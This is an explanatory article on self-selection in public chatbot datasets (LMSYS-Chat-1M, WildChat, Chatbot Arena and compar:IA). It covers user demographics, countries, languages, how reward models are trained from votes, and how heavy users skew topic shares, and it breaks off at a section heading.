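# Self-selection in crowdsourced chat preference data: LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat and Chatbot Arena

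## The public chat sites and how their data train a reward model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more. The companies behind the most popular chatbots hold vast records of what people ask but often withhold them for competitive reasons, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues noted in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023). Researchers elsewhere therefore rely heavily on a few free websites that academics opened in 2023. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are collections of conversations from such sites. Chatbot Arena is a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Its operators have released some of the votes.

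Visitors to these sites chose to come, rather than being sampled and invited. They typed what they liked and, on Chatbot Arena, chose whether to vote. This is called self-selection, and it means that people who take part may differ from those who do not. How much that matters depends on the target population, meaning the people and uses a dataset is supposed to represent. For example, a crowd of programmers would be a poor sample of everyone who uses chatbots but perhaps quite a good sample of people who buy coding tools.

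The site's operators have made different claims about how representative its data is. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described the prompts, which are the messages users type to a chatbot, as "accurately reflecting real-world LLM applications". Some months earlier, Zheng and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, had warned that data from the same website "might not fully represent the broader population".

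### What visitors saw and what the operators kept

LMSYS-Chat-1M and Chatbot Arena both come from a website run by LMSYS, a research collective centred at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2023, visitors could chat with a single model, pick two models and see their answers side by side, or enter a "battle" between two unnamed models chosen at random. The site was free, paid nobody and required no registration, but visitors had to accept terms of use that let LMSYS publish their conversations. To keep people coming back, LMSYS turned the comparison into something like a game and regularly published a leaderboard of the models.

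LMSYS-Chat-1M contains one million conversations from all three modes, which the group selected from a larger set collected from April to August 2023. Each record holds the text, the model's name, the detected language and the output of an automatic filter for harmful content. The group tried to remove personal information but kept unsafe conversations so that others could study them. The release leaves out the votes the site had collected, because Zheng and colleagues wanted to check their quality before publishing more of them. The site's layout also affected the data. Vicuna, a chatbot that LMSYS had built, was the default choice, and one version of it accounts for 490,712 of the million conversations.

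Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities built WildChat by putting a free chatbot on the model-hosting site Hugging Face and connecting it to the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. In exchange, users explicitly agreed to let the researchers collect their transcripts and request headers, the technical details that a browser sends with each message. The chatbot gave one answer to each prompt, and there was no leaderboard. The first full release has about a million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns. The documentation of a larger, later release, *WildChat 4.8M Full*, describes the headers (operating system, browser, language settings) as useful for linking conversations by the same user. It also lists the software that the researchers used to remove personal data and passwords.

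Only the battles on Chatbot Arena produce the votes that matter here. In a battle, the visitor writes any prompt and two models, labelled only A and B, answer side by side. The visitor can vote at once or continue the conversation until one model seems better. There are four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and it discards conversations that reveal a model or company name. Chiang and colleagues preferred this design to scores out of ten because a large and changing crowd would never share a grading standard, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they like more. Most of these conversations are short, averaging 1.3 turns.

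By January 2024 the group had gathered 243,329 such conversations from 90,051 users. An earlier public release of 33,000 conversations included both text and votes. In August 2024, LMSYS released a much larger log, with votes but no text, so that others could reproduce the leaderboard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed this log, which covers 1,799,991 battles and lists the two models, the vote, the time, the language and some tags describing the prompt for each. Without the answers, the log can't be used to train a model to judge them, but it is a detailed record of who voted and when.

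| Source | Period | Size | Estimated users | Models | Votes included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 conversations | 210,479 | 25 | No |
| WildChat, first full release | from April 2023 | about 1 million conversations | 204,736 | OpenAI's ChatGPT models | No |
| Chatbot Arena, early release | 2023 | 33,000 conversations | 13,383 | 20 | Yes, with text |
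| Chatbot Arena, as analysed in the 2024 paper | April 2023 to January 2024 | 243,329 conversations | 90,051 | 50 | Yes |
| Chatbot Arena, public vote log | 1 May 2023 to 14 August 2024 | 1,795,852 battles | 491,867 | 129 | Yes, without text |

The user counts are uncertain because they are based largely on IP addresses, as the sites did not ask people who they were. In the public vote log, each address appears as a scrambled code, called a voter identifier. Someone who votes at home and at the office can have two identifiers, and a whole university department can share one, so the true number of people could be lower or higher than the counts in the table.

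### From student project to company

Chatbot Arena has changed its name and owner since most of the public data appeared. In September 2024, LMSYS moved it to its own site, lmarena.ai, to give it more independence (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The following spring, the project, now called LMArena, announced that it was becoming a company and promised to stay neutral and open to everyone. It raised $100 million in May 2025, and that September it began selling evaluations to businesses and to the laboratories whose models it ranks. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million in a round that LMArena said was led by the investment firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm. Later that month it shortened its name to Arena.

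Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that Arena's evaluation business had reached annualized revenue of $100 million. In October, investors led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures valued the company at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

The crowd has also grown quickly. When Arena changed its name in January 2026, it reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and 60 million conversations a month. Five months later, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the site had over 10 million monthly visitors and had collected more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes since it began. The public log of August 2024 contains about 2% as many votes. Findings about the visitors of 2023 and 2024 may therefore describe today's visitors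 badly, and the direction of the error is hard to guess. The millions of current users could be more ordinary than those of a research demo, or they could be more of the same enthusiasts.

In the same post, Angelopoulos compared the site to a democracy and called voting "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". But unlike an election, the arena has no register of voters that would show who didn't vote, and nothing in its design determines which people it represents.

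### How votes train a reward model

A language model that has only learned to continue text does not reliably give the answers people want. Developers correct this partly with preference data, which are records of a prompt, two or more answers, and the answer that a person preferred. People cannot judge the millions of answers that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate human judgments. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which developers use to train the chatbot or to choose among candidate answers.

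The difficulty is that voters never supply numbers. They only say that one answer beat another. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor a strength s and turns the difference between two strengths into a probability of winning:

Pr(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A))) = σ(s(A) − s(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two equal competitors each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the stronger one a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

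Chatbot Arena's leaderboard applies this formula to chatbots, while a reward model applies it to individual answers to a particular prompt. For the leaderboard, Chiang and colleagues estimate one strength for each chatbot from all its wins and losses. In a reward model, a neural network computes each answer's strength, written r(prompt, answer), from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has voted on.

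Training makes the recorded votes as probable as possible under the formula. For each vote the network pays a penalty, or loss:

loss = −log σ(r(prompt, chosen) − r(prompt, rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the network scores the chosen answer far above the rejected one, and it grows without limit the further the network scores the rejected answer above the chosen one. After each batch of votes, an algorithm adjusts the network slightly to lower the loss.

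Suppose a visitor asks for a cake recipe, and a half-trained reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model puts the chance that a voter prefers A at σ(0.8), or 69%. If the visitor chooses A, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37. If the visitor chooses B, the loss is −log 0.31, about 1.17. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen, so a vote for B has more than twice the effect of a vote for A (0.69 against 0.31). If a hundred visitors vote on these answers and 70 prefer A, the total loss is lowest when σ of the difference equals 0.70, at a difference of about 0.85. If a different crowd voted on the same answers and only 40 preferred A, the best difference would be about −0.41, and the reward model would learn to favour B.

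A reward model trained in this way learns that one answer is better than another, but not whether either is any good. The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every answer's score would leave every predicted probability unchanged. Voters can report that neither answer is good with the "both are bad" button, but the loss above cannot represent that judgment. Chen and colleagues found that 17.0% of votes in the public log are "both are bad" and 18.7% are ties, so more than a third have no winner. A developer can drop those votes or, with the more general form of the loss, count each one as half a win for each answer. The second option treats two excellent answers and two useless ones alike.

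The reward model also never predicts the crowd's votes perfectly. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on seven preference datasets, including one from the arena, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The models scored 0.766 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the two outcomes. Careless or random votes surely account for some of the shortfall, and real disagreement between people may also contribute, because a model given only the prompt and the answers cannot take it into account.

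### The chain from visitor to recorded preference

Movva and colleagues describe a preference dataset as the product of three probabilities. Somebody writes a prompt x, models produce two answers a and b, and somebody attaches a label y that says which answer won:

Pr(x, a, b, y) = Pr(x) · Pr(a, b | x) · Pr(y | a, b, x)

The vertical bar means "given". This is a sensible description when a company pays people to label every pair. On a public website it leaves out who the person is and whether that person votes at all. With u for the visitor and v = 1 for the event that the visitor votes, the chain has five links:

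Pr(u, x, a, b, v = 1, y) = Pr(u) · Pr(x | u) · Pr(a, b | x) · Pr(v = 1 | u, x, a, b) · Pr(y | u, x, a, b, v = 1)

The formula describes a person who arrives, writes a prompt, sees two answers, votes or leaves, and prefers one of the answers. It simplifies longer conversations, in which later prompts depend on earlier answers.

Pr(u) describes who comes to the site, including their countries and languages. In Chatbot Arena's first year, Chiang and colleagues saw one to two thousand votes on a normal day and spikes whenever they added models or updated the leaderboard. The spikes suggest that some users follow AI news closely, although votes alone can't show what share of users do.

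The next factor, Pr(x | u), describes what a given person asks, from code to fiction. In 2024 Arena's operators suggested no prompts because they wanted a varied set. Arena's home page now suggests starting points such as building a dashboard, making a browser game and launching an online shop, so the site may influence what people type.

The platform determines Pr(a, b | x), because it chooses which models appear in a battle. The operators concentrated battles on models of similar strength, where an extra vote is most informative, and changed the sampling weights as models were added and removed. They can correct for this uneven sampling on the leaderboard because they know how likely each pairing was. They divide the weight of each vote by that probability, which approximates a tournament in which all pairings are equally common. They can't correct for visitors' own choices this way, because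 nobody knows the probability that a particular sort of person would arrive or vote.

The decision to vote, Pr(v = 1 | u, x, a, b), is the selection step that leaves the least evidence. By late April 2025, Arena had served tens of millions of battle pairings and collected a little over 3 million votes, so most battles ended without one. Suppose enthusiasts and occasional users arrive in equal numbers and write the same prompts, but enthusiasts vote after 30% of battles and occasional users after 10%. Enthusiasts would then cast three quarters of the votes. The answers may matter too, since a visitor who sees a clear winner has more reason to vote than one who sees two similar answers.

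The last factor is the preference itself, and it is the only one that a reward model tries to learn. What the model can actually learn is an average over the people who voted on a given pair of answers, in which each kind of person counts in proportion to

Pr(u) · Pr(x | u) · Pr(v = 1 | u, x, a, b)

The platform's choice of models does not affect this weight, because in a battle that choice does not depend on who is asking. The three remaining factors are all self-selection, and they multiply. If a group visits twice as often, asks a certain kind of question twice as often and votes twice as readily as another group, it has eight times the influence on how the reward model scores answers to that kind of question.

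The conversation datasets bear only on the early links. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat can show who came to two websites and what they asked, but they contain no evidence about who votes or what voters like. Chiang and colleagues found that the arena crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This supports the common defence that the arena's votes are of good quality, since it is evidence that voters were paying attention, but it doesn't show that the voters or their prompts are typical of chatbot use. A thousand careful votes from software engineers about Python code would also agree well with expert votes.

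## Who uses the sites, from which countries and in which languages

People chose for themselves whether to use WildChat or Chatbot Arena, but the way researchers built and advertised each site made some people much more likely to use it than others. Both research teams published figures on language, and WildChat's team also published figures on country. Neither team recorded users' age, sex, education or occupation.

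### How visitors found the sites

WildChat's researchers ran two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers post demonstrations of AI models and which most people have no reason to visit. One chatbot used GPT-3.5-Turbo, the kind of model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. The other used GPT-4, which OpenAI's own app offered only to paying subscribers. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) reported in *WildChat* that people shared the link on several subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree that the researchers could publish their data, which probably put off some people with confidential work.

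GPT-3.5 models answered about 76% of WildChat conversations and GPT-4 models the other 24%, so free access to GPT-4, though an obvious attraction, cannot explain most of the traffic. The researchers suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 for lack of money, and it did not overtake the GPT-3.5 service until January 2024. People in the United States could use GPT-3.5 for free on OpenAI's own site after registering. People who used it on WildChat must have had another reason, such as avoiding registration or living in a country that OpenAI did not serve.

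Zhao and colleagues suspected that anonymity made the data more toxic by attracting people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site with accounts. The conversations give this some support, since many visitors pasted in exact copies of prompts shared online for getting around a chatbot's rules. At least some of them therefore knew the communities that share such prompts.

Chatbot Arena's main attractions were its leaderboard and its free choice of models, which its operators promoted with blog posts and tweets. These appeal most to people who already know that dozens of models exist and want to find out which is best. Many visitors never voted, partly because the site also let them chat with a single model. Chiang and colleagues estimated that over a million users had visited by March 2024, but only about 90,000 had voted by January 2024.

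The builders of both sites acknowledged that their users were unusual. Zheng and colleagues wrote that most users of the LMSYS site were "LLM hobbyists and researchers" who wanted to test the latest models, but gave no figures. Chiang and colleagues used almost the same words a few months later, but only as something they "anticipate". Zhao and colleagues thought that most WildChat users probably belonged to the IT community, because of where the chatbot was hosted, and warned that coding questions might be overrepresented as a result.

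Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of WildChat conversations and found that only 6.7% of the English ones were about coding, while 61.9% were requests for creative writing or help with writing. WildChat's users may still have been mostly technical people, since programmers write stories too, but the result is a reason not to infer too much about a chatbot's users from the website that hosts it.

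### Age, sex and occupation

The large sites did not ask visitors about themselves, so the best available evidence comes from smaller volunteer projects that did. For *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) built a small arena to check whether their tests of chatbots in Danish agreed with the opinions of Danish speakers. Volunteers chose at least three prompts from a list of 100, compared the answers of two unnamed models and reported which model they preferred. The researchers advertised the project on social media and in newsletters, mostly through channels for AI enthusiasts and professionals. They also invited volunteers to give some details about themselves.

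The answers suggested a bias towards "young, male AI professionals". This roughly fits the advertising, and Chatbot Arena's operators used similar channels in 2023. The comparison is limited, though, because Holm and colleagues analysed only 477 responses, all from people willing to judge Danish text for a research project, and the background questions were optional. Chatbot Arena had far more voters and gave people a practical reason to visit, so its voters may well have been more mixed.

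*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues), which covers the service from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, found that early adopters were disproportionately male. If this was true of the best-known chatbot, it was very probably true of a research site that ranked chatbots. The arena's early voters were probably mostly young men with technical interests, but nobody knows what percentage they made up, so researchers cannot reweight the votes to match another population.

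### Countries and languages

WildChat estimates each user's location from their IP address. The United States had the largest share of users (21.6%), followed by Russia (15.6%), China (10.0%), Hong Kong (4.6%), the United Kingdom (3.8%), Germany (3.6%), France (3.4%), Japan (1.9%) and Canada (1.9%). Hong Kong had more users than the United Kingdom, though its population is about a ninth the size.

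LMSYS did not include users' countries in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so we can compare the sites only by language. The table below also includes OpenAssistant, a project in which about 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated chatbot conversations. The figures for Chatbot Arena are from Chiang and colleagues, and the rest are from Zhao and colleagues.

| Dataset | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish | French | German |
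|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 52.9% | 13.4% | 11.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | 77% | 5% | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |
| OpenAssistant | 56.0% | 4.1% | 10.3% | 17.6% | 3.3% | 3.9% |

The two LMSYS datasets are more than three quarters English, so a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena's early votes would have learned mostly from people writing in English. Spanish, French and German would each have accounted for less than 2% of the votes.

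Shares of the common languages are fairly reliable, but counts of the number of languages in a dataset are not. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues counted 154 languages with the program Polyglot, while Zhao and colleagues counted 65 with another program, lingua-py. Zhao and colleagues counted 68 languages in WildChat, including only those with more than 100 prompts, and presumably applied the same rule to LMSYS-Chat-1M.

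Such a threshold matters because language detectors make mistakes, especially on short prompts, computer code and lists of names. If a detector mislabeled 0.5% of a million English prompts and scattered them evenly over 100 other languages, each of those languages would gain 50 prompts. The purely English dataset would then appear to contain 101 languages, although the measured share of English would fall only to 99.5%. A threshold of 100 prompts would remove all the false languages. Zhao and colleagues described WildChat as having the most languages of any dataset they compared, but it had 68 and LMSYS-Chat-1M had 65, a difference too small to mean much.

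### Why so many WildChat users were in Russia and China

Russia, China and Hong Kong together supplied 30% of WildChat's users. One explanation for this unusual mix of countries is that WildChat offered ChatGPT's models in places where OpenAI did not. Two months before WildChat opened, The Jakarta Post reported in *ChatGPT frenzy sweeps China as firms scramble for home-grown options* (2023) that OpenAI did not let people in mainland China, Hong Kong, Iran, Russia or parts of Africa sign up for ChatGPT. China and Russia were still restricted in mid-2024, after the period that Zhao and colleagues analysed. WildChat's visitors did not have to sign up with OpenAI, because the researchers' server sent their prompts to OpenAI for them.

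If lack of access drew these people, WildChat should have attracted more of them than the LMSYS site, which was also free and required no registration but offered mostly other companies' models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 account for only about 15,000 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The Chinese share of WildChat is 5.4 times as large as that of LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Russian share is 4.2 times as large. The shares of Spanish and German, spoken mainly in countries that OpenAI served, are nearly equal in the two datasets. But the French share is more than twice as large in WildChat, although OpenAI served France. Something other than access, perhaps where people posted the link, can evidently double a language's share.

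Two independent sources show demand for ChatGPT in the restricted countries. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, searched scientific preprints for words typical of early versions of ChatGPT. They estimated that authors had used it in about 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, and that use was 7.7% higher in restricted countries than elsewhere. The gap appeared before China's first major legal chatbot became widely available. This weakens the access explanation a little, because it means that many people had ways to reach ChatGPT other than WildChat. Gordon (2023), in *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’*, reported from Hong Kong that Chinese users had found ways around the barrier by January 2023.

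Greater interest in AI might explain some of the Chinese traffic, but not the Russian. In *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024) counted tweets about AI tools up to May 2023 and compared them with the normal volume of tweets in each language. By this measure, Chinese speakers tweeted about the tools at 1.67 times the English rate and Russian speakers at 0.47 times. The evidence is weak, because both governments block Twitter and people who tweet in Chinese or Russian are unlikely to be typical of either country.

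Russian made up 10.3% of OpenAssistant's data, almost as much as in WildChat, even though OpenAssistant's volunteers did not come for free access to ChatGPT. A keen group of volunteers or a well-placed link can apparently produce a large Russian share without OpenAI's restrictions playing a part. The Chinese share of WildChat, however, is far above that of all three other datasets. The access explanation is therefore stronger for Chinese speakers than for Russian speakers, though it probably accounts for only part of the traffic from either group.

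The country figures may also understate how many users lived under restrictions, because a virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Shanghai appear to be in Los Angeles by routing their traffic through a computer there. ABC News' *Hong Kong is testing out its own ChatGPT-style tool* described VPNs as commonly available in mainland China.

In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) examined 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australian IP addresses between April 2023 and July 2025. English made up 60.7% of them, followed by Persian with 11.3% and Chinese with 5.7%. Ma and colleagues took the mix of languages as a sign of Australia's multilingual society, but Persian speakers are a tiny part of the country's population, and Iran was on OpenAI's list of excluded countries. Iranians using Australian VPN servers could explain the Persian figure. So could a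 few very active Persian speakers in Australia, since 11.3% is only about 4,300 conversations. Yoruba, a West African language, made up 3.1%, which may be partly a language detector's mistake.

The same analysis suggests that WildChat's users differed from ChatGPT's in what they used the chatbot for. Ma and colleagues used a language model to classify conversations from China, and samples of 8,000 from each of four other countries, as work-related or not, counting academic tasks as work. The work-related share was 83.8% in China, 61.1% in Australia, 53.0% in Canada, 51.0% in the United States and 40.9% in the United Kingdom. OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT users worldwide was 37.3%.

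Ma and colleagues concluded that the Australian conversations were unusually work-oriented, but all five countries were above OpenAI's worldwide figure, so much of the difference probably comes from WildChat rather than from Australia. The high Chinese figure fits the access explanation, since people who need ChatGPT for work or studies have the strongest reason to try to get around a restriction.

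WildChat's users may also have changed over time. Greetings, role play and personal reflection generally made up less than 10% of each month's Australian conversations until late 2024, but reached 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues suggested that people were broadening their use as they became familiar with chatbots. Such a fast change could equally mean that new people had joined or that a few had become very active. Anyone who uses WildChat as a source of typical prompts should therefore check which months the prompts come from.

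### How the sites' users compare with ChatGPT's

For many purposes the natural target population is everyone who uses chatbots, and the best records of these users come from OpenAI. Chatterji and colleagues found that by July 2025, when their study ended, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. The early gap between men and women had narrowed sharply, and use was growing faster in lower-income countries. In its summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI described users as resembling the general adult population.

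OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 people with typically female names accounted for most ChatGPT use worldwide, and that growth since July 2023 had been fastest in Africa and Asia. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the number of users at more than a billion and reported that people over 35 were sending a growing share of messages in nearly every country. In France and Czechia, their share rose by more than ten percentage points in a year.

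These records are also imperfect. OpenAI guesses gender from names and leaves out names that are not typically male or female. Its age figures cover only people who gave their age, and its language and gender figures exclude anyone under 18. The company also benefits from appearing to serve everybody. Still, the direction of change is clear enough. In 2023 ChatGPT's users were disproportionately male early adopters, so the arena's users may not have been very different from chatbot users in general. Since then, chatbot users have become less like the people who produced the public data. A reward model trained on votes from 2023 therefore represents today's users less well than it represented users at the time.

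WildChat and ChatGPT have similar shares of non-English use but different leading languages, so comparing only the shares can mislead. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that just over half of ChatGPT's active users mainly wrote in a language other than English. In WildChat, 47% of turns were in other languages. ChatGPT's leading languages after English were Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, whereas WildChat's were Chinese and Russian. Spanish made up only 2.7% of WildChat. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts users in 2026 and the other counts turns in 2023 and 2024, but these differences are unlikely to explain why the leading languages differ.

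OpenAI's regional growth figures leave out countries where ChatGPT does not operate, while three of the places where OpenAI barred sign-ups in 2023 supplied 30% of WildChat's users. WildChat therefore has too many Russian and Chinese prompts for a company studying what ChatGPT's customers ask, but those prompts might be the most useful part for someone studying what people around the world would ask if they had access to ChatGPT.

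### compar:IA, an attempt to bring in other people

An operator can try to change who uses its site by recruiting differently. The French government has done so with compar:IA, an arena run by the Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the state's digital affairs directorate. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, described its aims as teaching the public about language models and collecting prompts and votes in French. The government publishes this data for anyone to study. French accounts for only 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

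The site opened in October 2024, and its first version reused Chatbot Arena's code. Battles work in much the same way, but visitors can react to individual messages as well as vote on the whole conversation. Afterwards, the site estimates how much energy the answers used. Visitors don't need an account, and the site does not pay them or give them badges or rankings.

To make compar:IA easier for people who know little about AI, its designers avoided technical terms and added explanations. They also offered sample prompts for visitors who could not think of a question, but these accounted for less than 6% of queries. The site differs more from Chatbot Arena in how people hear about it. The team promotes it through schools, universities, public talks and workshops, including a group exercise called Les Duels de l'IA ("AI duels"), for which more than 1,400 potential facilitators have registered.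 PIX, a national platform that teaches and certifies digital skills, also uses the site in its course on AI.

By 7 February 2026, the French government's site compar:IA had recorded more than 300,000 unique visitors, 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes on conversations. About 89% of the data was in French and 8.6% in English, so the government succeeded in collecting mostly French data. According to its team, compar:IA is among the largest open collections of French prompts and preferences.

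It is much harder to tell whether the government reached a different kind of person. Like the American sites, compar:IA does not collect visitors' age, occupation, education or place of residence. Termignon and colleagues chose this to protect privacy and keep participation easy, but acknowledged that they therefore cannot compare groups of users or reweight the votes to match the French population. They also wrote that people already interested in AI or digital tools are overrepresented among users, and that outreach through educational and institutional networks reinforces this.

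Science and technology made up 17.7% of the prompt categories and education another 14.3%, which Termignon and colleagues thought might reflect heavy use in schools and universities. Recruiting through schools probably brings in people who would never have visited an AI leaderboard, but it replaces one skew with another by overrepresenting students and underrepresenting retired people.

It also changes why people take part. Termignon and colleagues argued that, without pay or prizes, the data reflects "spontaneous public engagement". That is doubtful for a student whose teacher has assigned the exercise. The student may be less of an enthusiast than a typical arena visitor, which would reduce the bias towards enthusiasts, but may also care less about the answers. Students could soon dominate the data, as the team expected more than 1.5 million of them to use compar:IA through PIX in 2026,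 about five times the number of people who visited the site in its first 16 months.

Other biases come from the site itself. Because the government may publish any prompt, people are reluctant to enter confidential work, and Termignon and colleagues believed that law, healthcare and company business were underrepresented as a result. Before release, an automatic filter removes every conversation in which it finds personal data, about 5% of the total. It probably removes more requests for help with letters and job applications than questions about science. The team also worried that visitors to any arena write short prompts to test the models instead of doing real tasks. The French branding may encourage more questions about French language and culture than people ask in daily life.

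The leaderboard that the team built from the votes in November 2025 is affected by all of this, and Termignon and colleagues described its rankings as "indicative rather than definitive". The project is now expanding to other European languages, starting with Danish. The team is also considering asking visitors for broad facts about themselves, such as how familiar they are with AI. Even optional answers would let the team check whether newcomers and enthusiasts vote differently, although the people who answer might not be typical of visitors either.

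## What the users ask for

Visitors to the LMSYS site and WildChat were not asked what they were trying to do. Researchers have to infer it from millions of prompts, and their results depend heavily on the method. For example, estimates of how much of WildChat is creative writing range from about 7% to 62%. Much of that range comes from how researchers define the category and whether they count conversations or users.

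### How researchers sort the prompts

One method uses an algorithm to find the groups. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts with similar meanings. A clustering algorithm groups prompts whose lists are close together, and a language model names each group based on some examples from it.

Zheng and colleagues sorted the user prompts from 100,000 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M into 20 clusters. They used k-means, an algorithm that adjusts the cluster centres to reduce the total squared distance from each prompt to its nearest centre. GPT-4 then summarised the 100 prompts closest to each centre. Coding and software was the largest topic, with five clusters. Three clusters contained unsafe material, and most of the others covered general knowledge, business and help with writing. In two clusters, many prompts followed the same template,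 and Zheng and colleagues suspected that scripts had submitted them in batches.

The clustering procedure influenced this result. K-means returns 20 clusters when set to 20, whether or not the prompts fall naturally into 20 groups. Zheng and colleagues left out prompts shorter than 32 characters, which removes greetings and many quick questions, and prompts longer than 1,536 characters, which removes pasted documents and long programs. They included follow-up prompts, so long conversations counted for more. They also warned that the clusters might not reflect real-world topics, partly because they had not removed duplicates.

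The other method sorts conversations into a preset list of categories. Zhao and colleagues did this for WildChat by running 1,000 conversations through a classifier, a small model trained to imitate GPT-4's choices among task types. Based on the first prompt, it put 61.9% of English conversations under "assisting or creative writing", 13.6% under analysis and explaining decisions, 6.7% under coding, 6.3% under factual information and 6.1% under mathematical reasoning. The researchers had not expected so few coding questions, but chance could move the coding figure by only roughly two percentage points in a sample of this size, so it does not explain the low share.

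A bigger problem is that the category names are too broad. "Assisting or creative writing" can cover a chapter of a novel, a cover letter and a product description, so its 61.9% share is not an estimate of how much fiction people write.

The two teams used different methods, so their results cannot show how far LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat differ. Some evidence comes from *WildVis* (2024), which introduced a tool for searching and mapping both datasets and described WildChat as leaning more towards creative writing. Its maps also showed a large group of requests in WildChat for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a group of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

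### Variety in Chatbot Arena's prompts

Chiang and colleagues sorted Chatbot Arena prompts into 600 clusters of at least 32 prompts each, using an algorithm that does not need the number of clusters set in advance. The largest cluster, requests for poems, held about 1% of the prompts, and most held less than 0.5%. Chiang and colleagues took this as evidence that the prompts are diverse and cover many real uses.

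The prompts are varied, but a kind of request can be common even if its clusters are all small. The algorithm put game programming in Python, basic Python, database queries, and multi-threading in C and C++ into four clusters, each with 0.2% or 0.3% of the prompts. If half of all arena prompts were about programming and the algorithm split them into 250 clusters of this size, poetry would still be the largest cluster.

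A varied set of prompts isn't necessarily typical, because it can contain every kind of request in the wrong proportions. Zhao and colleagues trained a copy of one language model on each of several datasets, including WildChat, and measured how well each copy predicted prompts from the other datasets. On two of those datasets, the copy trained on WildChat did better than every copy except the one trained on that dataset itself. This is good evidence that WildChat contains prompts like those in the two datasets, but not that it contains them in realistic proportions.

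The proportions of topics matter because models differ in what they are good at. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topic clusters and had a language model judge the answers of GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on game programming but only 53.3% on film recommendations. At those rates, GPT-4 would win 88% of battles on a site where 80% of prompts were about game programming and 20% about film recommendations. With the proportions reversed, it would win 62%.

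### A few heavy users wrote much of WildChat

People choose whether to use a chatbot and how often. When a dataset is made up of conversations, someone with a thousand conversations counts a thousand times.

Fiction is the clearest example. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) classified 34% of the 573,453 English conversations in WildChat's first full release as fiction. The researchers used a word list to set aside conversations that were probably not fiction, then had a language model check the rest for requests for fiction, including role play, fan fiction and erotica. They compared the model's labels with their own on 300 conversations. When the model labelled a conversation as fiction, it was right 97% of the time, and it found 94% of the fiction that the researchers had found.

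Just 2% of the users who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of it. Some of them requested the same story repeatedly, occasionally for months. One person asked for a time-travel romance about a news editor in more than 30 conversations, changing a few details each time. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%.

They estimated that about 10,000 people had asked for fiction, so the 2% who accounted for 80% of it were about 200 people. The figures imply that these 200 people produced about 156,000 conversations, or 27% of all the English conversations in the WildChat release.

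The gap between counting conversations and counting users follows a simple formula. Let n be a user's number of conversations and p the share of them that are fiction. Then

share of conversations = average of p + cov(n, p) / average of n

The covariance, cov(n, p), is positive when people with more conversations also ask for fiction more of the time. If heavy and light users wanted the same things, it would be zero and heavy users would not distort the topic shares. For fiction in WildChat, the last term is about 27 percentage points. The 34% is fiction's share of the training data if a developer trains a model on the whole dataset, while the 7.1% comes closer to describing what visitors came for.

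Both figures depend on knowing which conversations belong to the same person. Gupta and colleagues merged IP addresses from the same state or region if they had sent very similar prompts. This probably treated some strangers who had copied the same prompt as one person, and it would have failed to link a person's conversations if both their IP address and their topic changed.

### WildChat compared with Bing Copilot

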